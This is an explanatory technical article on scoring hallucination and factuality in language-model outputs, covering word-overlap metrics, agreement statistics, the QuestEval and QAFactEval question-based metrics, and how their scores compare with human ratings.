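# Scoring hallucination and factuality with QuestEval and LLM judges, and calibrating the scores against human labels

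## Hallucination, factuality and what an answer is scored against

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A hallucination is content in a model's output that is false or not supported by the source the model received. Developers cannot read every output to find out how often a model hallucinates, so they use automatic scorers. The common kinds are question-based metrics and LLM judges. Question-based metrics, such as QuestEval, generate questions from one text and compare the answers found in two texts. LLM judges are language models that read an output and return a verdict. Both kinds make mistakes, so developers also ask people to label a sample of outputs and use those labels to work out how far to trust the automatic scores.

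All of this depends on an earlier choice, which is what to compare the output with.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is whether a given source document supports an output (many papers call this factual consistency). Factuality is whether the output is true of the world, whatever source the model had. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that wrongly places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, "Mars" is faithful but false. "Paris" is true, but it counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness standard because the document does not support it.

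The distinction goes back to research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's bid to become mayor of London without giving the year of the election. The journalist's summary gave it as 2016, which was correct but not supported by the article. Of the journalists' summaries, 76.9% contained unsupported material, most of it presumably true. The models of the time also added unsupported material, but theirs was less likely to be true. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and only another 7.8% were unfaithful but true.

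Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, only for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host is out of date but has not hallucinated. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a single definition to cover all cases, in which a model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false in some reference world. The evaluator has to specify that world and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark that reply as contradicting the source, while a researcher testing general knowledge would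 mark it correct.

Whichever term is used, it seems right to require evaluators to name the reference they check outputs against, because a hallucination rate means little without it. Evaluators often leave it out. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024 in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*. Most checked outputs against the input. Only seven papers used external knowledge, and for 11 the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked against.

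### Gold answers, source documents and evidence to find

A gold answer is one that evaluators accept as correct in advance, usually because people wrote or checked it. The grader then only has to decide whether the output matches. But the questions have to be prepared so that each has only one answer, that answer is right, and the grader knows how much deviation to allow. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found problems with all three when they cleaned up SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Most of the questions they cut were near-duplicates, skewed the mix of topics, or relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. They dropped another 145 of the remaining 1,218 because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. They also replaced exact numbers with ranges, so any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022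 is accepted. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

Longer answers rarely match a single gold string, so evaluators score them against a list of facts instead. For the image questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), annotators listed the essential facts for each question. A response counts as accurate only if it covers those facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge.

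Scoring against a source document requires no gold answer, but it does require the whole document, a way to split the output into claims, and a rule that the document overrides the scorer's outside knowledge. A scorer that uses outside knowledge about the 2024 Olympics will wrongly fail "Mars" and pass "Paris" in the example above. A perfect faithfulness score is not evidence that the document itself is right. Some scorers can only read a long document in pieces, and Godbole and Jia (2025) found in *Verify with Caution* that this makes scoring worse for claims that combine facts from distant parts of the text. When they forced one scorer to read in pieces, more than 10% of its verdicts on such claims changed from supported to unsupported in 8 of 11 datasets.

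Often there is neither a gold answer nor a document, so the scorer has to find evidence. It needs a search tool, a way to judge which sources to trust, and a rule for claims on which the search finds nothing. Liu and colleagues recommend that claims nobody can evaluate be marked "unknown" instead of being counted as hallucinations. In a second round of work, annotators trained by Maynez and colleagues did this kind of checking by hand, using Wikipedia and Google Search. To reject one summary's mention of a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", they had to satisfy themselves that no such MP existed.

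People are also not especially reliable at checking factuality, which is a problem when their labels are the standard for judging other scores. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports, hid claims with known answers among the rest, and found the specialists' unaided verdicts unreliable.

The choice of reference can change which model looks better. Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on staying within a supplied document and 57.1% on answering factual questions from memory, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. Newer models have since replaced both. The two tests also use different prompts, so the differences in scores reflect different skills as well as different references. Even so, someone who chose between these two models using only one of the scores would have picked the weaker model for the other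 task.

A yes-or-no label also loses information, whatever the reference. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, points out that a medical summary which invents vomiting in the patient is far more dangerous than one which invents it in the patient's wife. He also wants to count statements that are true but misleading. His example is a basketball report that credits one player with leading the Grizzlies and then mentions another player's 15 points, without saying that the second player was on the opposing team. A scorer that checks facts one at a time would pass it. Readers also disagreed about whether a sentence about a team's "frontcourt" was a hallucination, because some took the word to mean two players and some three. Some of the disagreement between a scorer and a person comes from such differences in interpretation, and a better scorer will not remove it.

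### Why word overlap is a poor test of truth

When a gold answer is available, the scoring method that takes the least compute is counting shared words. The best-known measures of this kind are ROUGE, a family from 2004 for grading summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Researchers then set a pass mark, often 0.3.

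*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of word-overlap scores misjudging answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The gold answer is "1813", so only one of the reply's twelve words matches, and the correct answer fails with a score of about 0.15. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has, the model said "23 episodes". The gold answer is "24 episodes", so one of the two words matches, and the wrong answer passes with a score of 0.5.

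For the paper, three annotators labeled 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave to questions from real Google searches. ROUGE flagged 95.7% of the answers that the annotators called wrong (its recall), but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong (its precision), because it flagged nearly every answer. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE's precision as high, but the paper's table and abstract show the reverse.

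The sample makes ROUGE look somewhat worse than it is, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately looked for answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. But the gap was also large on the full set of 3,610 questions, where Mistral's accuracy with no example answers in the prompt was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge.

Many researchers also used ROUGE's labels to test hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to spot wrong answers without a gold answer, for instance from how uncertain the model was. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. One detector, perplexity, scores an answer by how low a probability the model gave its own words. On Mistral's answers it reached 0.852 with ROUGE's labels but only 0.584, not much better than guessing, with the judge's.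 *The Illusion of Progress* reports this in its abstract as a drop of "up to 45.9%", which is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.

That was the worst case among the main comparisons. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity did slightly better on average under the judge's labels than under ROUGE's. Answer length seems to explain much of the large drops that did occur. ROUGE marks long answers wrong whether or not they are right, so a detector that responds to length will score well against ROUGE's labels. On the same questions, the length of Mistral's answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE's labels, higher than perplexity's, and 0.634 with the judge's. Repeating the sentences in each answer, which adds no facts, raised measured performance from 0.852 to 0.964.

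The judge's labels can also be wrong, and its errors carry over into the corrected figures. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives some independent support for using a judge, since a basic one performed competitively with specialised detectors. It also found that label noise hinders detection.

### Measuring a scorer against people

The 200 answers from *The Illusion of Progress* can also serve to define the usual measures. Working back from the published figures gives these counts for the judge:

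| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 106 | 24 | 130 |
| People: incorrect | 3 | 67 | 70 |

Janiak and colleagues called a hallucinated answer "positive", as papers on detectors tend to do. From here on, "positive" means correct or supported, so what they called recall is specificity.

Sensitivity is the share of outputs people call correct that the judge also calls correct: 106 of 130, or 81.5%. Specificity is the share of outputs people call incorrect that the judge also calls incorrect: 67 of 70, or 95.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 88.6%. ROUGE passed only 30 of the 130 correct answers and flagged 67 of the 70 incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 59.4%. (Youden's J, which matters later for correcting scores, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.)

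Balanced accuracy averages a scorer's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. It is used because plain accuracy can be high even when a scorer detects no hallucinations. If 90% of outputs are correct, a scorer that passes everything has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. However, balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a scorer makes more often. On the ExpertQA dataset, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-7B, a smaller open model, had nearly the opposite rates and the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo misses more hallucinations and Bespoke-7B raises more false alarms, so it is better to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

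Cohen's kappa takes raw agreement and removes what two raters would reach by luck. The judge and the people agreed on 173 of 200 answers, or 86.5%. People called 65% of the answers correct and the judge called 54.5% correct. If those verdicts were unrelated, the two would still agree on 0.65 × 0.545 + 0.35 × 0.455, or about 51% of answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

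(0.865 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) ≈ 0.72

For ROUGE it is 0.14. Raw agreement and kappa can be closer than this. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims, or 90.3%, with a kappa of 0.87. The benchmark uses four labels, and agreement by chance is rarer with four than with two.

When people rate outputs on a scale, evaluators usually report how well the scorer's ratings correlate with theirs. Spearman's correlation compares the order in which people and the scorer rank the outputs, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, correlated at 0.197 with human judgements of faithfulness and 0.125 with factuality. A model trained to decide whether one text implies another did better, at 0.431 and 0.264. A scorer can correlate highly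 with human ratings and still get the average badly wrong, because rating every output 20 points too high doesn't change their order.

"Calibration" can mean correcting that kind of error. In machine learning, the word more often refers to confidence, where a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. In work on scorers, it means measuring a judge's errors against human labels and correcting for them. The calibration set consists of the outputs that have both a human label and a judge's verdict. The judge in the table passed 54.5% of the answers, while people passed 65%. Calibration uses the judge's known error rates to close that gap and doesn't require its stated confidence.

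## How QuestEval scores a summary

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) introduced a metric of the same name that compares a summary with its source document. The metric generates questions from each text, using words from that text as the correct answers, and a question-answering model then looks for the answers in the other text. The score depends on what the model finds. QuestEval needs no gold answers or reference summary (a summary that a person wrote for comparison).

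Because the document is the only standard, QuestEval measures faithfulness and not factuality.

### From SummaQA, QAGS and FEQA to QuestEval

Before they had models to generate questions, evaluators tested summaries by having one person write questions and another try to answer them from the summary, as Durmus, He and Diab recount in *FEQA* (2020). Later researchers automated both jobs.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* by Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) introduced one of the first fully automatic versions, now known as SummaQA. The metric blanks out a name in a sentence of the source article, and a question-answering model tries to fill the gap using only the summary. If the summary leaves out most of what the article covers, the model usually fails and the score is low. On machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, the model's confidence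 in the right answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings of relevance, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE. But SummaQA is poor at detecting hallucinations because all its questions come from the article, so none of them is about a sentence the summariser made up.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, reversed the direction with a metric called QAGS, which generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the article, and compares the answers. In one of their examples, a rugby report said Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, but the summary credited Kevin Sinfield. When asked who scored their first try of the season, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so the summary lost points.

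FEQA, from Durmus and colleagues, works in nearly the same way as QAGS, except that it takes the words in the summary as the expected answer and runs the answering model only on the article. Neither metric penalises omissions, so a summary that copied one trivial sentence from the article should score close to full marks on both.

QuestEval runs the check in both directions. Thomas Scialom, lead author on SummaQA, and Alex Wang, lead author on QAGS, worked on it.

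### Generating and filtering the questions

QuestEval goes through the same steps twice, once with questions from the summary and once with questions from the document:

1. A text-processing tool called spaCy picks out the nouns and named entities (people, places, organisations and so on). Each of these becomes an expected answer.
2. A question-generation model produces questions that have this answer. From "Buckingham Palace" and a news story about a royal guard, it produced "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?"
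3. A question-answering model tries each question on the text it came from. If the model doesn't return the expected answer, QuestEval discards the question.
4. The same model then tries the remaining questions on the other text. It can return an answer or the verdict "unanswerable".
5. QuestEval turns the results into a score, using a different rule for each direction.

Both models are versions of T5-base, a fairly small language model that Google released in 2019. Scialom and colleagues trained the answering model on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of paragraphs with questions and answers. They trained the question generator on the same data to produce the question from the paragraph and the answer. The generator processes 20 candidate wordings at a time, and QuestEval keeps each distinct one that passes the filter.

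Step 3 filters the questions because some generated questions are bad. If the model can't answer a question from the text the question came from, its failure to answer from the other text isn't evidence against the summary. However, a fact goes unchecked when QuestEval discards every question about it.

The "unanswerable" option matters just as much, because without it the model would have to pick some words from the summary even when the summary doesn't mention the subject. Durmus and colleagues had checked 100 question-answer pairs from FEQA by hand and found that the answering model behaved correctly on 78 of them. In most of its mistakes, it either answered a question that had no answer in the article or returned no answer for one that did.

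SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions, but crowd workers wrote them to look answerable. Unanswerable questions in QuestEval are usually easier to recognize, because the summary just doesn't cover the topic. Scialom and colleagues therefore paired SQuAD questions with random paragraphs from elsewhere in the collection and added them to the training data as unanswerable. This raised the metric's correlation with human ratings by 0.7 points out of 100 on one dataset and 1.9 on another.

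### Precision: does the document support the summary?

The questions from the summary produce QuestEval's precision. Write D for the document, S for the summary, and Q(S) for the set of questions from the summary that passed the filter. Each question q has an expected answer r, and A(D, q) is the answer that the model finds in the document. Then:

Precision = (1 / |Q(S)|) × Σ F1(A(D, q), r)

The sum runs over all pairs (q, r) in Q(S), and |Q(S)| is the number of pairs, so precision is the average F1.

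F1 here is twice the number of words two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. It ranges from 0 for answers with no words in common to 1 for identical answers. "Guard" and "Buckingham Palace guard" share one word and have four in total, so their F1 is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. If the model returns "unanswerable" for the document, the F1 is 0.

F1 is strict about wording. "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" name the same organisation but score 0 when compared. In their error analysis of FEQA, which also uses F1, Durmus and colleagues report that 16% of correct answers lost points in this way. In one case, "Donald Trump" was compared with "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

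### Recall: does the summary cover the document?

The questions from the document produce recall. Here the model looks for the answers in the summary, and P(unanswerable | S, q) is the probability it gives to the verdict that the summary contains no answer to question q. Each question also has a weight W(q, D) between 0 and 1 for how important it is:

Recall = Σ W(q, D) × (1 − P(unanswerable | S, q)) / Σ W(q, D)

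Both sums run over the questions from the document that passed the filter. The formula does not use the expected answer r, so a question counts as covered if the model predicts that the summary contains some answer to it, whether or not that answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule so that a summary that says "ACL" gets credit when the document gives the full name. They acknowledge that a summary can also get credit for a wrong answer.

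QuestEval weights questions by importance because a summary has to leave most things out. SummaQA treated every question equally, so omitting a minor detail lowered a summary's score as much as omitting the main event. For QuestEval, Scialom and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions matter. They took CNN and Daily Mail articles with human-written summaries, generated questions from each article, and labelled a question important if the answering model could find an answer in the human summary. W(q, D) is the classifier's estimated probability that question q is important, given the article D.

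QuestEval needs no reference for the summary it is scoring, but its training used human-written summaries. The weights reflect what CNN and Daily Mail editors chose to include, which may differ from what other readers want. Scialom and colleagues give the example of a contract, where the buyer and the seller could care about different clauses.

The classifier seems to have learned something about which questions are important. In summaries that people had rated for relevance, the share of questions that were both important and answered correlated with the ratings at 37.6 (out of 100). The correlation was −33.5 for important questions that went unanswered and only −5.7 for unimportant questions that were answered.

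### Combining the two

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

QuestEval = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Suppose QuestEval generates four questions from a summary, and the answers from the document have F1 scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5. Precision is the mean of these scores, 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

Suppose also that the document produces five questions. "Answerability" in the table is 1 minus the probability of "unanswerable".

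| Document question | Weight | Answerability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Total | 2.8 | | 1.68 |

Recall is 1.68 / 2.8 = 0.60. With equal weights, it would be 0.55. Questions 2 and 4 are both almost unanswerable from the summary, but question 2 has a much larger weight. Raising its answerability to 0.9 would increase recall to 0.83, while doing the same for question 4 would increase it only to 0.66.

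The score is 2 × 0.625 × 0.60 / (0.625 + 0.60) = 0.61.

A shorter summary could also score 0.61 if all its answers matched the document, giving a precision of 1, and its recall was 0.44. The combined score doesn't distinguish the two summaries, even though only the first contains a claim that the document doesn't support.

### The Buckingham Palace example

Scialom and colleagues illustrate the metric with a news story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. The question from the document is where the Changing of the Guard took place, the expected answer is "Buckingham Palace", and the classifier rates the question as important. They compare three summaries. The first gives the location as Buckingham Palace, the second gives it as St James's Palace, and the third gives no location.

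They mark the second and third summaries as failures, but under the recall formula only the third loses credit. The model finds an answer in the second summary ("St James's Palace"), so it should assign a low probability to "unanswerable", and the summary gets about as much credit for this question as the correct one.

QuestEval detects the error through precision. A question about the location generated from the second summary has "St James's Palace" as its expected answer, but the document gives "Buckingham Palace". The penalty is only partial because the two answers share the word "Palace", so their F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4 instead of 0, which is higher than the F1 for a correct abbreviation.

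Checking whether each name in the summary also appears in the document would have missed this error, because the story mentions St James's Palace as the base of another detachment of the guard. The question helps because it ties the name to the event.

### How closely the scores matched human ratings

Scialom and colleagues tested QuestEval on two sets of summaries that people had rated. They reported Pearson's correlation, multiplied by 100, which measures how closely QuestEval's scores and the human ratings follow a straight line.

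The larger set comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which collected summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from 16 models. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: consistency (the paper's term for faithfulness), relevance, coherence and fluency. The crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with the experts', and the QuestEval tests used the experts' ratings. The experts agreed poorly with each other at first, but a standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores.

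The other set, QAGS-XSUM, is from Wang and colleagues. It has 239 summaries that BART, a model from 2019, wrote of BBC articles. Three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each summary, and their agreement was only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The table gives the main results. The "references" column shows the number of human-written summaries each metric used per article. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words, so different words with similar meanings can match.

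| Metric | References | SummEval: consistency | SummEval: relevance | SummEval: average of four | QAGS-XSUM: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 11 | 20.3 | 31.9 | 23.1 | – |
| BERTScore | 1 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| ROUGE-1 | 11 | 18.1 | 35.6 | 22.2 | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 1 | 11.0 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 13.2 |
| SummaQA | 0 | 8.3 | 26.2 | 9.9 | – |
| QAGS (reimplemented) | 0 | 20.4 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 17.5 |
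| QuestEval, full score | 0 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| QuestEval, equal weights | 0 | 43.7 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 30.4 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0 | 46.5 | 22.2 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0 | 30.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.9 |

The main result was QuestEval's average of 33.5. BERTScore averaged 23.1 with 11 references per article, and 11.8 with one, which is what most large datasets have. QuestEval's result was a large improvement for 2021, and it didn't require anyone to write references.

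However, that average covers relevance, coherence and fluency as well as consistency, so it is the wrong number for judging hallucination detection. On consistency alone, the full score had a correlation of 42.0, compared with 46.5 for precision alone. On QAGS-XSUM, the figures were 29.0 and 32.7. Adding recall improved QuestEval as a measure of overall summary quality but made it less accurate on faithfulness. The learned weights had a similar but smaller effect. Compared with equal weights, they raised the correlation with relevance from 37.5 to 39.2 and lowered the correlation with consistency from 43.7 to 42.0.

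Anyone who wants a hallucination score from QuestEval should therefore use precision alone. The full score can rise because a new model's summaries cover more of the document, even if they contain just as many unsupported claims, and it can fall because the summaries are shorter. Durmus and colleagues argued in 2020 that evaluators should measure choice of content and faithfulness separately. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) followed this approach in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, using only the questions from the summary when they compared QuestEval with QAFactEval, a later metric.

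What the two formulas measure is a stronger reason to use precision alone than the size of the gaps in correlation. With 239 summaries, a correlation of 32.7 has a 95% margin of roughly 11 points either way. The difference between the two correlations is less uncertain because both versions of the score come from the same summaries, but 3.7 points could still be chance. QAGS-XSUM is also a weaker test than SummEval, because Scialom and colleagues used it to compare models and settings in order to keep SummEval unseen.

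SummEval is also limited because most of its summaries were faithful. All but three of the model versions averaged at least 4.65 out of 5 for consistency, so the correlation depends heavily on a minority of bad summaries. Many of these models mostly copied sentences from the article, and a metric that does well on their output may do worse on freer paraphrase. The lower correlations on QAGS-XSUM, where the summaries reword the article much more, fit with this.

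The highest correlation, 46.5, means that precision accounts for about 22% of the variation in the experts' consistency ratings, which is too little to tell whether a particular summary contains a hallucination. A precision of 0.8 also doesn't mean that 20% of the claims are unsupported, because wrong answers can get partial credit and correct ones can get none.

The comparison with QAGS is harder to interpret. QuestEval's precision score is computed in almost the same way as QAGS, but its correlation with consistency on SummEval was more than twice as high (46.5 against 20.4). Scialom and colleagues suggest that the question generator, the simpler filter and the extra unanswerable questions all contributed. Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 54.5 for their own version of QAGS on a different sample, 235 CNN and Daily Mail summaries from a single model. The same metric can evidently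 correlate well on one set of summaries and poorly on another, so it's risky to compare correlations across papers.

These results are also old. The summaries came from models that predate ChatGPT, and the comparison includes no LLM judges.

Speed was a further drawback compared with ROUGE. QuestEval took about 2.5 seconds per document on one consumer graphics card. Most of this went on generating questions from the document, which is longer than the summary, although developers can store those questions and reuse them for other summaries of the same document. Precision alone doesn't need them at all. Considering one candidate wording at a time instead of 20 is also faster, and it lowered the average correlation only from 35.6 to 34.4. (The paper doesn't explain why both numbers are higher than the 33.5 in its main results.)

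### Where the released code differs from the paper

The current code's default scoring differs from the published formulas. The version string in the *QuestEval* README lists F1, BERTScore and answerability as the measures for comparing answers. Kamoi and colleagues describe the resulting similarity as the average of the three.

A version of QuestEval for text that describes data tables added BERTScore to the metric. Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data-QuestEval* that a table may contain "Place of birth: France" where the text calls the person French. Word overlap would count this as a mismatch, while BERTScore would penalize it less.

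For detecting hallucinations, the bigger change is that answerability now counts towards precision. In the St James's Palace case, the published formula scores the wrong answer at 0.4. In the averaged version, answerability is close to 1 because the document does say where the event took place. Even if BERTScore were 0, the average would be (0.4 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.47, and BERTScore is likely to be well above 0 for the names of two London palaces. The default code therefore scores this kind of error higher than the paper's formula does.

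The classifier that weights the questions is off in the README's default example and turns on when the user selects the summarisation task. But the developers warn that the code has changed since the paper and that the classifier's input format is no longer correct. The model card for the released classifier, *t5-weighter_cnndm-en*, specifies the input as the answer, the question and the document, in that order. The developers recommend an earlier version of the code to anyone who needs the weights.

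For this reason, Repro's *Scialom et al. (2021)* uses version 0.0.1, as the developers advised. This independent package makes the metric easier to run. Its maintainers reproduced the examples in the README but did not test whether the code reproduces the correlations in the paper.

It is also unclear which data the main models were trained on. The version published at EMNLP in November 2021 describes models trained on SQuAD 2.0 and lists results with NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, in a separate row. In an earlier preprint, Scialom and colleagues described the main models as trained on both datasets, but reported the same scores to the decimal. One description is presumably wrong. The discrepancy may not matter much, because the NewsQA models had the same average score of 33.5, though they scored 40.6 instead of 42.0 on consistency.

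QuestEval has so many variants that a score means little unless the version is known. The code produces a version string that records the models and settings, and Rebuffel and colleagues recommend reporting it with every score. Even then, a score is hard to interpret in isolation. In the README's example, a garbled sentence in which the winner of a medal "has also been given to" an award scores 0.54 against its source.

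Researchers still use QuestEval, especially where reference summaries are scarce. In *QFS-Composer*, Đuranović and Robnik Šikonja (2026) adapted it to Slovene and scored summaries of 21 news texts from four language models. Average scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.43. They attributed these low scores partly to QuestEval's reliance on exact matches between answers, since language models tend to paraphrase. The summaries also responded to a user's query, so some of the omissions that lowered recall were deliberate. Scores rose when they weighted every question equally and replaced the probability of an answer with a yes or no. But they had no human ratings, so the higher scores are not evidence that these changes made the metric more accurate.

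## Choosing the parts of a question-based metric, and where such metrics fail

QAGS, FEQA and the precision half of QuestEval all ask questions about a summary and look for the answers in the source document. They differ in which words they ask about, which models write and answer the questions, and how they compare the answers. Because their developers tested them on different data, it was hard to tell which of these choices mattered. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, changed one part at a time on the same data, then combined the best versions into a new metric with the same name as the paper. (Alexander Fabbri was also the lead author of SummEval.)

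### What each part is worth

Suppose the document reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." QAFactEval makes four steps out of this:

1. Answer selection takes "the Bucks" from the summary as an expected answer.
2. Question generation produces "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. Question answering finds "the Rockets" in the document.
4. Answer comparison gives the pair "the Bucks" and "the Rockets" a low score, 0.20.

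A filter similar to QuestEval's drops any question that the answering model can't answer from the summary. An answerability penalty gives a question a score of 0 if the model finds no answer in the document. The final score is the average over the questions that weren't dropped.

Fabbri and colleagues tested the parts on SummaC, a benchmark that combines six sets of summaries with human labels. The task is to classify each summary as entirely consistent with its document or not, so one error is enough to fail it. Because the metric returns a number, they chose a pass mark on 80% of the validation data and measured accuracy on the other 20%. The best combination scored 77.5, and the table gives the score after replacing only one of its parts.

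| Part | QAFactEval's choice | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer selection | Noun phrases | Longest possible noun phrases | 75.7 |
| | | Named entities only | 66.4 |
| Question generation | BART-large, trained on QA2D | BART-large, trained on SQuAD | 74.3 |
| | | T5-base, as in QuestEval | 67.0 |
| Question answering | Electra-large | T5-base, as in QuestEval | 76.1 |
| | | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7 |
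| Answer comparison | LERC, a trained model | Answerability only | 73.3 |
| | | Word overlap (F1) | 71.7 |
| | | Exact match | 68.4 |
| Safeguards | Both | No filter | 73.8 |
| | | No answerability penalty | 72.1 |
| | | Neither | 67.4 |

Asking questions only about named entities does badly because summaries contain few of them. The metric found an average of three per summary, compared with more than ten noun phrases, so it left most of each summary unchecked.

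The choice of question generator matters about as much. The best one was trained on QA2D, a dataset that pairs statements with questions about them, and tends to reuse the summary's words. Its questions averaged about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 10 for the other generators. Only 20% of the words in its questions were not in the summary, compared with 47% for QuestEval's generator, whose questions sometimes included made-up details.

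A long, clumsy question can work better than a short, fluent one. One summary said the pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. A fluent generator asked, "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" The answering model replied "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored 0.30 against the expected answer. The QA2D generator asked, "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" This barely makes sense, but it led the model to answer "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.

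Swapping the answering model lowered performance by less than two points. However, all of these tests still used Electra-large to classify questions as answerable or not, and the replacements only supplied the wording of the answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant for judging answerability.

Much of the metric's signal comes from judging whether the document can answer each question. A version that ignored the answers and just counted the answerable questions scored 73.3, higher than word overlap. Penalising unanswerable questions matters because a wrong answer often appears in the document in another context. A model forced to answer may return those words, and the metric will count a match. But the penalty can also lower the score of a true statement. For a summary that said "The band will perform two shows", the model wrongly judged "Who will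 perform two shows?" to be unanswerable, so the statement scored 0. If the model had been forced to answer, it would have said "Twisted Sister", and the statement would have scored 0.80.

Differences of about a point in the table are probably noise, because the test used so little data. The losses also can't be added up, because each run replaced only one component and kept the best version of the others.

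Some of these choices matter less with newer models. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) presents a similar metric for plain-language summaries of medical research, and reports no significant difference between an older tool, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o for selecting answers, or between LERC and BERTScore for comparing them. But processing the summary one sentence at a time, rather than whole, raised the AUROC from 0.847 to 0.964.

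### QAFactEval against QuestEval and entailment

On SummaC's test data, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 77.8% and QuestEval 68.2%. The 14% improvement reported in the QAFactEval abstract is relative, and the absolute gap is 9.6 points. Part of the gap may come from using QuestEval's full score instead of its precision alone.

The best entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, scored 75.7%. It compared each summary sentence with every sentence in the document, kept the highest support score for each summary sentence, and averaged those scores over the summary. QAFactEval beat it on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, QAFactEval scored 84.1% and the entailment model scored 89.8%.

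Question-based and entailment-based metrics perform similarly, but they seem to make somewhat different mistakes. When Fabbri and colleagues trained a small network on labelled summaries to combine the two kinds of score, average balanced accuracy rose to 79.5%. This was the only average in their comparison that beat earlier metrics by a statistically significant margin.

Entailment metrics are much faster than question-based ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Just ClozE!*, timed QuestEval at 4.37 seconds per summary, QAFactEval at 1.96 and an entailment metric at 0.19. Their own metric blanks out a name or noun phrase in the summary and has a model fill the gap from the document, without writing questions. It took about 96% less time than question-based metrics and correlated about as well with human ratings.

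### When a false detail spoils the question

Kamoi and colleagues tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on summaries in which people had marked the individual false words. They found that both metrics were bad at locating the errors, even though question-based metrics score each noun phrase separately.

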